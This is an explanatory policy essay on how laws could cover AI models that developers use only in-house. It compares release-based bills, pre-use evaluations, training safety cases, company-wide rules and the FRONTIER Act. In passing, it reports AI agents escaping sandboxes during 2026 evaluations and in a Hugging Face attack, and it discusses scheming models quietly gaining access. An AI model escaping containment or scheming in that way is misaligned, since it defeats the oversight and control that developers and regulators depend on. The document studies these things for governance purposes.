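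The other concern is theft, and confidentiality rules protect against it less well because they do not deter a spy who steals a model's weights from a regulator. Each additional person with access also gives an attacker another target. The Decoder reports that when a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect access to such models, its spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions. The power to switch off logging adds to the concern. Without logs, a developer cannot learn which tests the evaluators run and train the model to pass them, but it might also fail to notice somebody copying the weights.

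Officials can reduce the security risk of an inspection by leaving the model's weights on the developer's computers. The implementing regulation lets the Commission request access to the computers that host a model, so evaluators could run their tests there and take away only the results. This would work for most questions about what a model can do. It also weakens the security argument against inspection, because a company that lets hundreds of its own staff work with a model can usually accommodate a few vetted visitors.

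## Proposals to move the line

Officials can demand access to a model only if a law covers it. Legislators and researchers have proposed attaching legal duties to a model's release, its first use inside the company, its training, or the company that develops it. These proposals differ most in how they treat a model that its developer never releases.

Suppose a company trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $200 million. It builds the model into an agent that writes code and starts training runs, and 200 of its researchers use the agent for two years. The company never releases the model. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI development and earns $40 million a year from an older product.

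### Keeping the duties at release

If all duties began at release, this company would have no duties for its agent. The rule would be cheap to follow and easy to check. Two bills in Congress largely take this approach, although both address the danger of losing control of a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a set compute threshold would have to take part before they could market their models. Evaluators would look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and for ways people might lose control. Kwon and Casper observe that these risks are typical of in-house systems. But they read the bill as enforceable only by blocking release,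 so a developer could refuse to take part and keep using its model in-house.

The AI Kill Switch Act (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to shut down their most expensive AI systems. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill applies only to systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and only if the company offers the technology to third parties and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The model in the example is expensive enough, but the company meets neither of the other two conditions, so the bill would not cover it.

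The bill also counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department might argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that it was still doing "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and could perhaps extend them to unreleased models, but it would have no power to change the exclusion for testing.

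Duties that apply at release would also cover less if companies kept more of their best models for internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competition may push companies to do this, and that some of the most capable systems may only ever be used in-house.

### Evaluating a model before staff use it

Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, propose that developers evaluate their most advanced systems before using them internally. Developers would test whether a model schemes and whether their controls would hold if it did. Stix and colleagues worry mainly that a scheming model could help build its successors, or replace human safety researchers, and gradually gain access and resources unnoticed. They also fear that a company could use advanced systems to accumulate power out of public view.

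In the example, the company would run these tests before giving the 200 researchers the agent, and describe the results in a system card for selected staff and government agencies. An oversight board would supervise the decision to go ahead, and a separate team would monitor the agent's use. Researchers would get different levels of access based on their needs, and the company would agree emergency plans with the government. The proposal has several layers because each is likely to miss something. It addresses companies, not legislators, but its authors say they did not choose this focus based on a view about where intervention would work best. They suggest that governments could offer energy supplies and better security in return for information.

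A law based on this proposal would apply before the two years of use begin, which is its main advantage over waiting for release. But legislators would have to specify what counts as use. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the developing organisation. Read literally, that includes giving a model to the company's own testers, so the developer would have to evaluate the model before its testers could use it. A workable law would need an exception for testing.

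That exception would leave out the work that caused the 2026 break-ins, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped during evaluations. A duty to evaluate every model before internal use could lead to more hacking tests, so it would need to include rules on how developers isolate those tests.

### A safety case for training

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to prepare them since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must show that the activity is safe enough, so missing evidence weakens the operator's case. By contrast, a shallow evaluation of an AI model can make the model look safe because it finds nothing wrong.

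An AI developer would write its safety case before a large training run. The company in the example might include results from smaller models trained in the same way, and tests showing that the training environment has no route to the internet. It would also need a stopping rule, such as a commitment to pause the run if an intermediate version completes more than 30 of 100 hacking tasks. At each checkpoint, it would compare the new results with its original assumptions and revise the case if the assumptions no longer held.

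Of the four designs, this one deals most directly with harm during training. For example, a safety case could have required OpenAI to stop its training run of 20 September 2026 as soon as it detected the agent's alleged escape.

Good evidence is hard to find so early. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a model's capabilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training, and may not be settled until it ends. A safety case written before training could offer little evidence about what the model will do, so it would have to rest mainly on whether the developer can contain a model that turns out worse than expected, which testers can at least check.

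In 2024, California nearly imposed duties on AI developers that applied before training. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to plan how to test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid these harms, and the Attorney General could have sought damages if it failed to do so and such harm resulted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

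SB 1047 would have covered the example's model even if the company never released it. The bill required the developer to describe its precautions and take care, but not to prove in advance that the model would be safe, so it required less than a full safety case. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, does not include that duty of care.

### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say that a legislature could count spending on computing power alone.

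The example company spends $1.2 billion a year, so the rule covers it even if no official knows that the agent exists. This partly solves the problem that officials need information about a model before they can ask for information about it. Officials still have to learn what the company spends, and a private company might not publish its accounts, but a budget this large is harder to hide than a model.

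The rule determines only which companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what those companies should have to do, and disagree with each other about some of the details. The lightest version would have companies disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest version would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear plants.

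The main argument for moving the line is that some dangers come from how a company works rather than from the properties of any one model. A thief might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models abroad. An employee might sabotage the monitoring system, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such sabotage. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A capable agent may lack any knowledge of how to make biological weapons, while a weaker model in the same company has a good deal of that knowledge but cannot act on it. Both models could pass if the rules only required each to be assessed separately.

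Some proposals compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not normally become riskier because of what its manufacturer does later. American law therefore regulates many financial firms based on their size but regulates drugs individually. The comparison fits an in-house agent particularly well because the company keeps retraining it, controls what it can access and runs the computers it works on.

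Covering the company also avoids some awkward questions about counting computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Suppose the example's agent discovers how to train models with much less computation, and the company uses that method to train a successor below the legal threshold. A law based on computation would have to specify whether the successor inherits the agent's status, and states might answer differently.

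Under a company-wide rule, the developer would regularly report on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. It would separately report major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially, which would probably include allowing the agent to start training runs. The law would no longer have to define a "new model", but it would have to define a "major decision", and the company would usually be the first to apply that definition.

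A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests for common control in banking. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that such an attempt would be fairly obvious.

They find it harder to answer the objection that the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If many developers could build a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, regulating only the biggest spenders would not be enough. They concede that they have no very good answer apart from heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. But the largest developers would still create risks of their own, so the objection is a reason to add other rules rather than drop this one.

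Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which a company comes under the law by training one large model, but its duties then cover all its risky activities. They consider this a sensible intermediate step. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already work partly this way.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes the same compromise further. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The example company had revenue of $120 million and spent $3.6 billion over three years, so it is large under this bill, although its revenue is far too low for it to count as large under the state laws.

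The bill defines "deploy" as supplying a model to a third party, but most of its duties do not depend on deployment. The company would have to register, hire an outside auditor every year, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the Department of Commerce a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Its framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The bill omits the word "extensively", which California's law leaves undefined. A new Commerce official would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

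Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more demanding than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework.

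In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That would remain partly true under the FRONTIER Act. A verifier could find the safeguards inadequate, and the developer would have to explain in writing how it intended to respond, but the bill leaves later regulations to specify when the developer must correct them.

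The bill would also change incident reporting for unreleased models. It lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without requiring, as California does, that someone die or be injured. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill has no exception for tests, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

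The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary could use this power to stop the 200 researchers from using their agent, but would need to know about the danger. The threshold is also high, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's.

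Under the revenue test, a company with revenue of $15 million a year, or $45 million over three years, would not count as large, even if it spent $5 billion of its investors' money on an unreleased model. It would have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not need a framework, an audit or summaries of internal risk. The Commerce official could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover this company because the rule has no revenue condition.

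The table applies each proposal to the example company.

| Proposal | What brings a company under it | Effect on the unreleased agent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training compute, with enforcement at release | Evaluation that the company could refuse | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering an expensive system to others and earning $500 million a year from it | None | In a House committee |
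| SB 1047 | Training compute and cost | Safety plan before training, and a duty of care | Vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | Training compute, then revenue and spending | Framework, audit and regular summaries; possible emergency order | In two House committees |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Spending | Company covered, duties left open | Not a bill |

Neither House bill has much time left, because bills that have not passed by early January will lapse and have to be introduced again. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends, but it is still in the Homeland Security Committee.

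As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A company with $900 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI over three years could then lose its state duties on internal use without gaining equivalent federal ones.

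On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stronger rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear what form AI legislation will take in the new Congress.

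### The case for leaving internal work alone

A serious objection to requiring an evaluation before every internal use, or a safety case for every training run, is the delay. Researchers try out many versions of a model, and most of these experiments endanger nobody. If a company gave its staff 20 new versions a year, and one team needed two weeks to evaluate each, the evaluations would take 40 weeks. Safety researchers who study deliberately flawed models would have to wait too.

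Legislators could reduce the delay by requiring an evaluation only when the company gives a model new powers, such as internet access or permission to start training runs. Experiments on a closed network would then need no approval. Company-wide reporting would interfere less with individual experiments, unless the law copied the supervision of nuclear plants.

Direct cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. If an audit cost $5 million, the example company would spend about 0.4% of its annual AI budget on it. The expense would be harder on smaller companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says basing coverage on research spending would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. A high spending threshold would address much of this objection but would miss a dangerous model from a company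 with a small budget.

Internal deployment is also hard to define. Kwon and Casper describe in-house systems that call on other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and start training runs that alter later versions. No single check can capture the combined risk, and it may be unclear where one system stops and another begins. This causes the most difficulty for a duty to evaluate a system before first use, because the developer must identify both the system and when its use begins. A safety case requirement is somewhat easier to apply because a large training run has a planned start, but less so if the developer trains continuously. Regular company reports avoid much of the problem because they can cover all of a company's systems together.

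Every design except waiting until a model is released would give more outsiders sensitive information about unfinished models. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on the premises. These precautions would make leaks less likely but not eliminate them. Regulation could also improve security. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on individual models may overlook how a developer guards its training methods and screens its staff, while company-wide rules could cover both.

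It is harder to say whether officials could understand what they received. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their own countries but will struggle to regulate development at the global frontier. He argues that enforcement is fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses because it is difficult to verify what developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical expertise in government to remain scarce, and favour a spending threshold partly because non-specialists can follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models.

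This objection is strongest against safety cases, because an official would have to judge an argument about a model that does not yet exist. It is weaker against a duty to disclose, though someone would still have to read the disclosures. The FRONTIER Act would bring in private expertise through licensed verifiers. It would also require an annual government report on whether there are too few verifiers and whether they are too close to the industry, so its sponsors evidently see both as risks.

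Mandatory evaluations could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties could have this effect, because a developer could avoid the law by not investigating. A developer would have a similar reason to test a useful agent lightly if a bad result might force it to withhold the agent from its staff. Independent testers would help, as would requiring the test regardless of what the developer expected to find.

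Leaving internal work to the developers would avoid most of these difficulties but would mean relying on voluntary commitments. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. A company may have good reasons to revise a commitment as it learns more about its models. Without a legal duty, however, it can also do so just when the commitment becomes expensive. If the model is used only inside the company, outsiders may never find out.
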